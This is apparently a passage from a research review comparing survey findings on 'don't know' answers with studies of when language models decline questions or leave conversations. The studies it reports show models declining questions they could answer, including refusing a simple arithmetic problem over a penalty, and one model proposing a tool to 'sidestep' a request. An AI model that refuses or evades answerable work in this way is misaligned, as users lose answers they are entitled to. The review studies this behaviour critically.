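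Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that 37% of the people who would have declined answered at random when they could not decline, while the rest had a preference. The share answering at random was 73% in the low-information group and 4% in the high-information group.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the overall share of random answers is. Suppose that 68% of people who give an opinion support a policy, and that 15% of people decline when they can. If those 15% would otherwise choose at random between support and opposition, removing the option to decline lowers support by 2.7 points. If they would split like everyone else, support stays the same. The actual shift averaged 1 point across the eight questions, which would suggest that about 37% of them answer at random. But the 95% interval for that shift runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the share could be anywhere from none to over four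 fifths. The method also counts people who take a shortcut, such as following their party, as having a preference if their answers split like everyone else's.

### Paying people to remember

The findings on facts and opinions are compatible if effort helps people more with opinions than with facts. Someone who has never considered flood defences can form a view they would defend by thinking about taxes, insurance and the last time the river rose. But thinking harder won't tell them how long a senator serves if they never learned it, and often won't if they have forgotten.

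People can recall some forgotten facts with effort, though. In *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, Prior and Lupia (2006) tested how many by paying people to try harder. In October 2004, shortly before the US presidential election, they gave 1,220 Americans an online quiz of 14 questions on politics and economics. They promised a random half of them a dollar for each right answer. Separately, they gave half of the respondents one minute per question and the other half 24 hours for the whole quiz.

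| Average right answers out of 14 | No payment | $1 per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per question | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours for the quiz | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The quiz had no "don't know" option, and its instructions encouraged everyone to guess. It therefore measured how much people's scores improve with effort, but couldn't show why people decline to answer. Prior and Lupia concluded that ordinary surveys underestimate how much political information people have in memory, because people offered a dollar gave 11% more right answers than those who weren't, with the same one-minute limit.

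But the gain was only half a question in 14, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to nearly a full question. Some of it may have come from respondents thinking for longer and making better estimates, rather than remembering more. One question asked what percentage of Americans lived in poverty and accepted any answer within six points of the official 12.5%. Another gave the national debt in January 2001 and asked for the figure closest to the current debt.

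Payment raised the scores of people who followed politics "some of the time" from 3.9 right answers to 5.2, but it didn't improve the scores of those who followed it least. One plausible explanation is that the first group had learned facts that took some effort to recall, whereas the second had fewer facts to recall.

In the experiment, men averaged 0.8 more right answers than women without payment and 1.3 more with it. Differences in willingness to guess had little chance to affect these scores, because almost nobody left a question blank.

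Giving people 24 hours to answer raised scores further, but they could use that time to look up the answers or ask someone, so the higher scores don't show that people remember more when they have a day to think. Prior and Lupia treat those scores as a measure of how well people can find political information when they need it.

The payment result is consistent with some people declining even factual questions to save themselves effort. The people in Sturgis and colleagues' study who guessed at chance level might have remembered a few more answers if they had been paid to try. But if most people who decline could remember the answer with a little effort, paying them a dollar a question would probably have made more difference.

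### Recalled facts and constructed answers

The important factor is how far a person can get towards an answer by thinking, and this doesn't depend entirely on whether the question asks for a fact or an opinion. People can estimate the poverty rate from what they know about their own town. But someone who doesn't know who pays the estate tax has little to reason from when asked whether to abolish it, even though the question asks for an opinion. That may be why so many people declined to answer the estate tax question, and why low-information respondents split so evenly when they couldn't decline.

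Opinions raise a further problem, because researchers disagree about what counts as having one. According to Krosnick's theory, someone who says "no opinion" to avoid forming a judgement during the interview has withheld a meaningful answer. Converse thought an opinion formed on the spot might not be worth recording. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything that went on in the respondent's mind and still disagree about whether the decline was a loss, which they could settle with an answer key if the question were factual.

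Test questions for language models differ in the same way. If a model learned nothing in training about where an obscure singer was born, more reasoning is unlikely to produce the answer. But a logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so more reasoning can make a right answer much more likely. Saving effort is therefore a much more plausible reason for a model to decline a puzzle than a question about a birthplace.

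Researchers should therefore estimate hidden knowledge separately for recall questions and reasoning problems. Suppose a model declines 20 of each, all requiring short written answers that are hard to guess. When forced to answer, it gets 1 of the recall questions and 16 of the reasoning problems right. Combining them gives an h of about 0.43, which is far from the rate for either kind. Researchers should also give the model as much room to work through the reasoning problems as it had when it declined. If they demand an immediate answer, it may get only 3 of the 20 right, and it will seem to have declined because it couldn't solve them.

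The human results can't replace this measurement, even on questions of recall. When people gave a best guess after declining, they did no better than chance, whereas OLMo 3 7B, in Moon's experiment, was right on 32% of the short-answer questions it had declined. h also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that knows nearly every answer on an easy test can have a high h even if it rarely declines a question it knows, as in the example where 90 people in 100 knew the answer. Researchers comparing models with people therefore need to report both how often each declines questions it can answer and what share of its declines are on such questions.

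## Adding an "Unknown" option to a model's choices

Survey researchers usually need two groups of people for a split-ballot experiment, but the same language model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Zipeng Ling and colleagues, reports the closest language-model counterpart to the survey experiments. Ling's team tested three commercial models on 500 questions from each of six datasets. In two of the datasets, the model decides whether a claim is true or false based on some premises. FLD consists of computer-generated puzzles with nonsense facts such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness", while FOLIO has premises that people wrote in more natural language. The other four datasets contain multiple-choice questions with four options each, on science (ARC),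 general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA) and logical reasoning (LogiQA).

The models answered every question without a decline option and then again with "Unknown" (or "Uncertain", in FOLIO) added to the choices. Every question had a correct answer among the original options. The table gives the results for the true/false questions as percentages, with the percentage of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

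| | Right without option | Right with option | Wrong without option | Wrong with option | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 38.1 | 7.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 23.5 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
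| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

On average, the models declined 34.5% of the true/false questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, they declined only about 2.3%, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano got a smaller share of questions right in LogiQA (50.6%) than in FLD. With the option, it declined 5.6% of the LogiQA questions and 69.4% of those in FLD.

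The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. The tested models ran on a partner company's own computers, and Ling and colleagues warn that this made them perform very differently.

### What the declines cost and saved

Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation" and argue that the extra option triggers it, rather than genuine uncertainty. However, the models mostly declined questions they were more likely than usual to get wrong. Had they declined 34.5% of the true/false questions at random, their wrong answers would have fallen from 20.7% to about 13.6%, but wrong answers fell to 6.0%. The option removed about 71% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

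Whether the "Unknown" option improves the overall score depends on the error penalty λ. Per 100 questions, the models would score 79.3 − 20.7λ without the option and 59.5 − 6.0λ with it. The option therefore raises the score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.35 times as many points as a right answer gains. This break-even point ranges from about 1.2 to 1.5 across the six combinations of model and question set.

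The option would lower the score from 58.6 to 53.5 at λ = 1 and raise it from 17.2 to 41.5 at λ = 3. The instructions mentioned no penalty, so the models had no information about which value of λ applied.

### Asking again without the option

Ling and colleagues then took the true/false questions that each model had declined and asked them again without the "Unknown" option. The models answered about 66% correctly, which gives the estimate of hidden knowledge mentioned earlier, h ≈ 0.32. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations, so h ranged from about 0.05 to 0.67. The lowest value came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which accounts for a third of all the declines. That model declined more than any other, but by this measure it could answer almost none of the questions it declined there except by guessing.

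The second request removed the option, but it also told the model to pay more attention and said that the model could reason out the answer from objective factors, which implied that a definite answer existed. Because the request came in the same conversation, after the model's earlier reasoning, it also gave the model a second attempt.

The original run without the option gives another estimate of h. With the option, the models gave 19.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions and declined 34.5. If their accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, they were originally right on about 57% of the questions they later declined. Guessing would get half of those right, so h is only about 0.15. Much of the hidden knowledge in the rerun may therefore come from the second attempt. Comparing the two original runs question by question would give a better estimate than either figure.

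### When "Unknown" is a wrong answer

In both logic sets, "Unknown" is also the correct label for a claim that the premises neither prove nor disprove. Ling and colleagues left such claims out of the main test, but the models had no information about this. When given 600 such claims, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. A model that chose "Unknown" for a provable claim may therefore have answered wrongly rather than declined.

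Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too difficult or because it didn't contain enough information. The models cited insufficient information for 94.6% to 100% of their declines. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that models deny being able to answer questions they can answer. But a model that tried and failed to find a proof, then wrongly concluded that none existed, would give the same explanation.

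In one published example, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether Kendra is presidential. Without the "Unknown" option, it linked five facts and correctly answered "True". With the option, it noticed that no single fact stated that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, failed to infer this from the other facts, and answered "Unknown".

This resembles satisficing, since the model stopped early when it had an acceptable way to stop. But a model with no tendency to save effort could also stop early, by treating its failed search as evidence. If the only possible answers are "True" and "False", a model that finds neither a proof nor a disproof has reason to keep looking. Once "Unknown" is also possible, the same failure is evidence that "Unknown" is correct.

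A second example suggests that some right answers in the two-option version may not reflect knowledge. The premises were that Jack was an employee or a wage earner, that all such people are human, and that Jack was either a human or a phone. If "either" means one but not both, Jack can't be a phone, so the claim that he is an iPhone is false. With the extra option, GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Without it, the model answered "False".

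Ling and colleagues think the reasoning in the first case already contained the right answer. But showing that a claim doesn't have to be true doesn't disprove it. A model that had shown only this would still pick "False" if its only alternative were "True", and it would be right whenever the claim was false, without having solved the problem. If 66% of the declined claims were false, a model that always did this would match the accuracy of the rerun without any hidden knowledge. Separate rerun results for true and false claims would show whether this happened.

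### A random word as the third option

Ling and colleagues tested whether the meaning of "Unknown" mattered by replacing it with "Indeterminate", "I don't know", "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Even the random words changed the decline rate by at most 6.2 points. The models chose these words, and one described "Cerulean" in its reasoning as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues concluded that the extra option itself causes the declines, regardless of its wording.

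However, the instructions still asked whether each FLD claim was true, false or undetermined, with "uncertain" in place of "undetermined" for FOLIO. A model that judged a claim to be undetermined could report this only by choosing "Cerulean". The experiment shows that models can work out what an odd label stands for. Showing that any third option causes declines would require instructions that ask only whether the claim is true or false.

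The same detail complicates the comparison with multiple-choice questions. Their instructions told the model to select one of the options and listed "Unknown" as the fifth, but never suggested that a question might have no definite answer. The difference between 34.5% and 2.3% could come partly from the instructions and also from the type of question, because a model can compare four answers and choose the best even when it can't prove that any of them is right. Changing the true/false labels to A, B and C, while keeping the rest of the prompt, had little effect.

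### Reasoning and late layers

Ling and colleagues also propose that the models reach the right answer in their reasoning and then override it in their final answer. To test this, they used a smaller language model to judge whether the written reasoning supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the true/false questions, the smaller model failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning texts written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of those written with it. Accuracy fell much more, by about 20 points, so the option seemed to affect the final answer more than the reasoning.

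The results for the declined questions support this idea less. Of the reasoning texts, 40.6% pointed to the correct answer, 37.4% to the opposite answer and the rest to neither. Among those that pointed to either answer, 52.0% were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Without the "Unknown" option, the figure for the same questions was 58.2%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone don't show that the answer was still present at the end of the reasoning.

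Ling and colleagues also found evidence inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers compared a prompt that allowed only "PROVED" or "DISPROVED" with one that also allowed "UNKNOWN". Allowing "UNKNOWN" sharply raised its probability in the last eight of the 33 layers.

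A rise is unsurprising, because the first prompt never mentioned "UNKNOWN" as a possible answer. It would be evidence of an override only if the middle layers already contained the correct answer, which the researchers did not measure directly. The probability of "UNKNOWN" was also nearly as high on questions the model got wrong without the option as on those it declined. In the version tuned to follow instructions, the two groups differed by about one log unit.

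At the final layer, the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" rose by 11.7 in the version of the model fine-tuned on example instructions and responses, 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This suggests that learning from example responses made the model more likely to use the option, but it doesn't show whether the additional declines were mistaken.

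### Proof length, training and size

The models declined FLD puzzles more often when the proofs were longer, with a rank correlation of 0.32 between the number of steps and declining. Even for proofs of one to three steps, the rate of declining could exceed 20%. Longer proofs require more work and offer more chances to make a mistake, so this pattern is consistent with models declining to save effort and with models declining because the puzzles were harder for them.

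Chance had little to do with which questions the models declined. When Ling and colleagues asked each declined question three more times, the models declined all three times in 66.1% of cases. If the models had declined independently each time at the average rate, that figure would have been 8.2%. But a model that can't solve a particular puzzle should also decline it repeatedly. Moving the "Unknown" option to a different position changed the decline rate by at most 4.1 percentage points, and making the models' choice of words more random raised it by at most 7.4 points.

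Training and size had larger effects. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models, before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made the two smallest models more accurate and more likely to decline. On FLD, their decline rate rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. Tuning also made the two largest models more accurate, but hardly changed their decline rate.

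One reason may be that the training examples use the same response for questions nobody can answer and questions the model finds too hard, so a model could learn to give that response whenever a problem looks difficult. Ling and colleagues propose this explanation, and it fits the results for the small models, but they did not vary the training examples to test it.

### Confidence measured before the option exists

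*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, tests whether a model's confidence in its answer predicts whether it will decline. If the option to decline were enough to make a model decline, confidence should predict little. The paper measures confidence before the option is available.

Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 short factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer. In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, so that it better matched how often such answers were right. In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The researchers then estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline.

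| | Right without option | Right with option | Wrong with option | Declined | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | About 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 67.5% |

The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

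In all four models, confidence in Phase 1 predicted whether the model declined in Phase 2. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia material, or any of the ten numerical measures of the question's meaning and structure. This counts against the idea that the models simply decline certain kinds of question, although those ten measures captured only 23% of the variation in the full description of the questions.

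The fitted thresholds are less certain than they look. For GPT-4o, the published coefficients of a simpler statistical model that uses only confidence give a threshold of about 56% rather than 77%. GPT-4o also shifted gradually from declining to answering as its confidence rose, so it declined some questions it was confident about and answered others it wasn't confident about.

The models could also report their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These reports helped to predict declines even after the researchers accounted for the first measure of confidence, but they were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and another was wrong, the reported confidence was higher for the right one only 53% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model may therefore decline because it is unsure, even though its uncertainty may have little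 to do with whether its answer is right.

### Changing the model's confidence

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They recorded its internal activity on questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low. They then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average. Adding the difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

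Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without intervention. On the same questions, its decline rate rose to 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence as much as they could, and fell to 7.0% when they raised its confidence as much as they could. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the model's internal activity changed.

But the researchers selected the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the decline option. The difference between the two groups might therefore reflect a tendency to choose that option as well as confidence in an answer, and adding or removing that tendency would change the decline rate. A direction calculated from Phase 1, which had no decline option, would better separate confidence from the tendency to decline.

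Gemma did reasonably well on the extra questions it answered when its confidence was raised. It answered 33.5% of the questions with its confidence lowered, getting 59.2% of those right, and 93% with its confidence raised, getting 53.7% right. These figures imply that about 51% of the extra answers were right, twice the rate expected from blind guessing. But that is only eight points below its accuracy with confidence lowered, so the signal that controlled declining did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

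Confidence also doesn't fully explain which questions Gemma declined. Its internal activity in Phase 1 helped predict its later declines even after the researchers allowed for both measures of confidence and the difficulty of the question. They don't yet know what this extra information represents. It doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of whether the answer was right, because a separate measure of that knowledge predicted declines no better than chance.

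### Real uncertainty and lost answers

Ling and colleagues infer that many declines don't express real uncertainty, since models can answer correctly when forced to. Kumaran and colleagues' results show why this doesn't follow. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each question is uncertain, but it will still get most of them right if it has to answer.

The same subtraction as for the true/false questions gives a rough estimate of how often the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment had been right in Phase 1 on the questions they later declined. For every 100 questions, GPT-4o declined 56.6 and gave 33.7 fewer right answers than in Phase 1. Assuming its accuracy on the questions it still answered didn't change, it had been right on about 60% of the ones it declined.

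| | Estimated accuracy on declined questions | Chance accuracy | h | Error penalty at which the option breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, true/false | 57% | 50% | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 25% | 0.46 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 66% | 25% | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 80B | 59% | 25% | 0.45 | 1.42 |

On these estimates, the models whose declines followed their confidence had more hidden knowledge than those Ling and colleagues describe as showing abstention inflation. Some of the difference comes from questions with answers that are easy to rule out. One asked who had won an engineering award in 2010 and included "Golden Gate" among the answers. If a model can rule out two options on every question, it can guess half of them correctly, and h for GPT-4o falls from 0.46 to about 0.19. Either way, evidence that confidence drives declines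 doesn't show that the declines are worthwhile.

According to the last column, all of these models do better with the option if the penalty for a mistake is three times the reward for a right answer, and all do worse if there is no penalty. Even DeepSeek, which declined 82% of the questions, would have been right to do so if the penalty were high enough.

### Medical questions

The option has a smaller effect in medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of open and commercial models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and another medical question set. Each question came in four versions, with or without an option to decline and with or without a key fact from the case description.

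Adding the option made the models decline slightly more often, and they declined most often when the key fact was also missing. Accuracy on the complete questions changed little. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples, hardly affected how often they declined.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by how many options a model would need to list to include the correct answer 90% of the time. These lists generally grew more when the researchers added the "Unknown" option than when they removed the key fact. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the option makes models more uncertain. However, part of the growth could be automatic, since the added option is one more item that could appear on the list. Adding an irrelevant medical answer instead of "Unknown" would show how much of the growth is automatic. In some tests, GPT-4.1 produced longer lists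 but also more correct answers when it had the "Unknown" option.

Human reviewers read 49 questions with the key fact removed and judged that a clinician would hold off answering 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family declined only five of those 38, and also declined two questions that the reviewers thought it was reasonable to answer. With so few cases the exact rates are uncertain, but these models clearly declined too seldom. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri et al., 2026) likewise found that models rarely declined medical questions, even when the question itself was hidden.

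The instructions may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Kumaran and colleagues. Machcha and colleagues told the models that one option was correct and asked them to try their best to select it. Kumaran and colleagues falsely warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". With those instructions, four models declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions without such a warning, and no model declined more than 7.4% of any set, including LogiQA, on which accuracy was similar to that in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. On four-option questions, adding a way to decline seems to have little effect unless the instructions also encourage the model to use it.

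## How the wording of the option changes declining

Long before language models existed, survey researchers found that the way an interviewer offers "don't know" affects how many people choose it. The interviewer can leave the option out and record a "don't know" only when someone volunteers it. Reading it out with the other answers ("or don't you have an opinion on this?") makes it easier to choose. A filter makes declining easier still. The interviewer first asks whether the person has an opinion at all, and asks the question itself only if they say yes.

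### Filters and what they suggest

In the experiments Schuman and Presser published in 1981, explicit options and filters led about 22% of respondents, on average, to decline. George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and Alfred Tuchfarber found about 24% in 1983. Across 11 sets of experiments published between 1964 and 1991, the average was 16%, ranging from 9% to 24%.

Some of these differences come from the wording. "Do you have an opinion on this or not?" allows any opinion, but "Have you thought much about this issue?" implies that an opinion should be based on some thought. A listed option can set a high standard too. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals. When they added a choice for people who didn't have enough information about the courts to say, "don't know" answers rose by 22 percentage points. The ratio between the other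 answers stayed the same.

Hippler and Schwarz (1988), in *"No opinion"-filters*, explained such results by what people infer from the wording. A strongly worded filter suggests that detailed, difficult questions will follow. Someone who generally leans for or against nuclear power may decide that a leaning isn't enough to answer them, and so report having no opinion. The same person would have answered if the interviewer had simply asked which side they were on. On this account, the filter raises the standard people think an answer must meet, and they decline because of what the interviewer seems to want rather than to save effort.

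The two explanations are hard to separate because a person who expects a series of hard questions can avoid them all by saying "no opinion". An experiment could separately vary how many questions people expect and how hard they expect them to be. People who want to save effort should decline more often when told that many easy questions will follow, while people who feel unqualified should decline more often when told that a single hard question will follow.

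Leaving the option out also implies that a reasonable person would have a view. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) found that a substantial number of people gave opinions on three public issues that did not exist, and attributed this largely to pressure from the form of the question and from the way interviewers handled "don't know" responses. There may be no neutral wording that reveals how many people have an opinion.

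### Giving a model a confidence threshold

Models don't necessarily react to wording as people do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models questions based on classic survey-wording experiments. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, especially those trained further on human ratings of their responses. The size of a filter's effect on people is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model.

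A more direct approach is to tell the model when to decline. In the last phase of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues reused their 1,000 four-option factual questions. They told GPT-4o to choose an answer, privately rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, and give the answer only if the rating was above a threshold T. Otherwise, it was to output "5", meaning it wished to consult an all-knowing model. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

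GPT-4o declined more often as T rose, but it didn't follow the rule exactly. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the fitted chance of declining is

1/(1 + e^(−(T − T₅₀)/31)), where T₅₀ = 1.80C − 97.6.

Here C is the model's confidence as a percentage, and T₅₀ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. When C is 80, T₅₀ is about 46. At that confidence, a model that followed the rule would always answer at T = 50 and always decline at T = 90. By the fitted formula, GPT-4o declines about 53% of the time at T = 50 and 80% at T = 90.

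Some of this gap may come from the measurement. C is based on the probabilities the model assigned to its answers in an earlier phase, whereas the instruction referred to a private rating. When the researchers had asked for confidence ratings in words, those ratings correlated only weakly with C, so GPT-4o may have followed its private ratings more closely than the formula implies.

Saved effort probably doesn't explain the extra declines, because GPT-4o replied with a single digit whether it answered or declined.

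The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B. It declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. A model can't be more than 100% confident, so at T = 100 it should have declined every question. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced decline rates above 80% at T = 100. For the main experiment they used one that produced a rate of 100%. That paraphrase replaced "seek the advice of an oracle LLM" with "access an oracle LLM for help" and made other similar changes. Because they chose it for its high decline rate, the results show that Gemma can use a threshold, but not that it will with a typical wording.

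### Announcing the penalty for a mistake

Mohamadi and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to work out when to decline. They tested 11 of the leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), MedQA (1,273 medical questions) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions).

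Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a response. In the penalty conditions, the prompt also included a scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models had to maximise their expected reward. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 99%.

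The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, the 11 models gave about 70,000 responses across the five conditions without declining once, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Even with an error rate of 6%, a model facing the largest penalty would lose an average of 5.06 points per question, while declining every question would have scored 0.

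There were some exceptions on GPQA, which had the hardest questions in the study. GPT-4o declined 22 questions (4.9%) with no stated penalty and 93 (20.8%) with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat went from 7 to 49. Accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74% across the models, and the penalty may have had more effect there because the models were uncertain about more of their answers.

Two published examples show that a model can consider the penalty for a wrong answer and still choose badly between answering and declining. In one, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a salary problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response given the five-point penalty, then gave a wrong answer. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 cited the risk of losing 25 points and declined to add up three groups of kittens, a problem that needs one multiplication and two additions.

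Evidence from Mohamadi and colleagues shows that stating a penalty is an unreliable way to make a model cautious. They conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. That is too strong as a general claim, at least for GPT-4o, given the results with explicit thresholds.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also told models how answers would be scored, but their scoring rewarded declining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a numerical confidence rating and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model declined, the researchers pressed it for a best guess.

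If a right answer earns R, a mistake costs λ and declining earns b, answering pays when

p > (λ + b)/(R + λ).

When R = 1, a reward for declining raises the threshold for answering by the same amount as an equal penalty for effort. The points in I-CALM set this threshold at 0.70.

The researchers compared this prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. They used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Without either prompt, the models declined less than 4% of the questions. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published rates.

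| | Declined with plain instruction | Right when pressed | Declined with I-CALM | Right when pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 30% | 31% | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | About 30% | 55% | About 10% |

The accuracy figures are close to h for short-answer questions like these. The plain instruction made Llama decline almost every question, including those it could answer. With I-CALM, all three models withheld fewer right answers. Gemini's decline rate barely changed, so its improvement came from better selection of which questions to decline.

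Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simple external rule that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and keeps as many as I-CALM does. They report that I-CALM was on average 28.7% better than the best alternative at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of that gain comes from Llama, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, while GPT-5 mini did 8% worse than with the external rule.

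Removing parts of the prompt changed how often GPT-5 mini declined. The rate fell from 44% to 24% without the points and to 32% without the principles. Removing the request for a confidence rating raised it to 75%, possibly because a rating gives the model another way to express doubt. It can answer and report a confidence of 0.4, whereas without the rating it has to choose between a plain answer and none.

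The principles made the model decline an additional 12% or so of all the questions. If pressed to answer, it would have been right on roughly a third of these questions, so answering them would have lost points on average under the announced scoring.

The model didn't treat the points as a precise rule, though. The researchers tried extreme point values on GPT-5 mini. They apparently left the principles out of the prompt, since the results for the standard points match that version. The decline rates below are again calculated from the published figures.

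| Points for right / wrong / declining | When answering pays | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | Above 70% confidence | 31% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | Above 1.4% | 25% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | Above 99.4% | 31% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never | 57% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect, even though about 42% of the model's answers were wrong. A reward of 40 for declining made the model decline much more often, but it still answered 43% of the questions, although it could have earned far more by answering none. The announced reward seems to have worked as a general encouragement to decline.

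### A tool, a phrase or a question

The form of an exit can matter as much as its wording. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) compared several ways of letting models leave a conversation, using the same conversations for each. Leaving a conversation differs from declining a factual question, since models often left because of harmful or unpleasant requests.

In two versions, the researchers described the option in the instructions at the start. The model could call a software tool to switch to a new conversation in one version, and write "SWITCHCONVERSATION" in the other. In the third version, the researchers inserted a message after the model's reply, labeled it a "well-being check", and asked the model to choose one symbol to continue or another to leave. In all three, they told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

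Three open models continued real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and chose to leave 0.28% to 32% of them, depending on the model, the form of exit and the set of conversations. Ensign and colleagues lowered this range to 0.06% to 7% after correcting for two problems. First, a model could be up to four times as likely to leave when it read replies written by a different model. Second, models could misunderstand the inserted question about their well-being. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 8,319 apparent choices to leave when asked, 22% were mistakes, such as treating the question as text to translate.

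The order of the choices had the largest effect on a small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, when it was asked the inserted question after 59 harmless requests. It chose to leave 59% of the time when that choice came first and 11% when it came second. It had no general tendency to leave when it had the tool or the phrase. The order effect wasn't consistent across models or even within one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it reversed between groups of requests, and for Qwen2.5-7B it reversed with a shorter version of the question.

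Changing the wording of the option mostly affected how often models left, while changing its form also affected which conversations they left. In a post accompanying *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign writes that a desire to leave had seemed likely to be "fairly deeply held" and so less sensitive to wording or method. The results contradicted that expectation. Ensign still thinks such preferences could be meaningful, because different prompts may put the model in different internal states.

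Models' unfamiliarity with the option explains some of the variation in declining. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called the tool repeatedly, 13 times in one example, before answering the user, even though the calls had no effect. A model may also overlook a tool described at the start of a long conversation, whereas an inserted question is always recent.

Models can also treat an option as a way to decline when it wasn't meant as one. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word. In its written reasoning, the model proposed using the tool to "sidestep the issue" and avoid an unwanted request. Similarly, models in Ling and colleagues' experiment chose the option "Cerulean" when they couldn't decide whether a claim was true.

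A model may also draw conclusions from the question itself, as people do from a filter. *What drives LLM bail?*, a small follow-up that used only the inserted question, found few cases of a model leaving without also refusing the request. In one, the model wrote that the question was clearly a test or role-play, and it chose to leave because that better fit the theme of the revolutionary manifesto it had just written.

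### Why some wordings work and others don't

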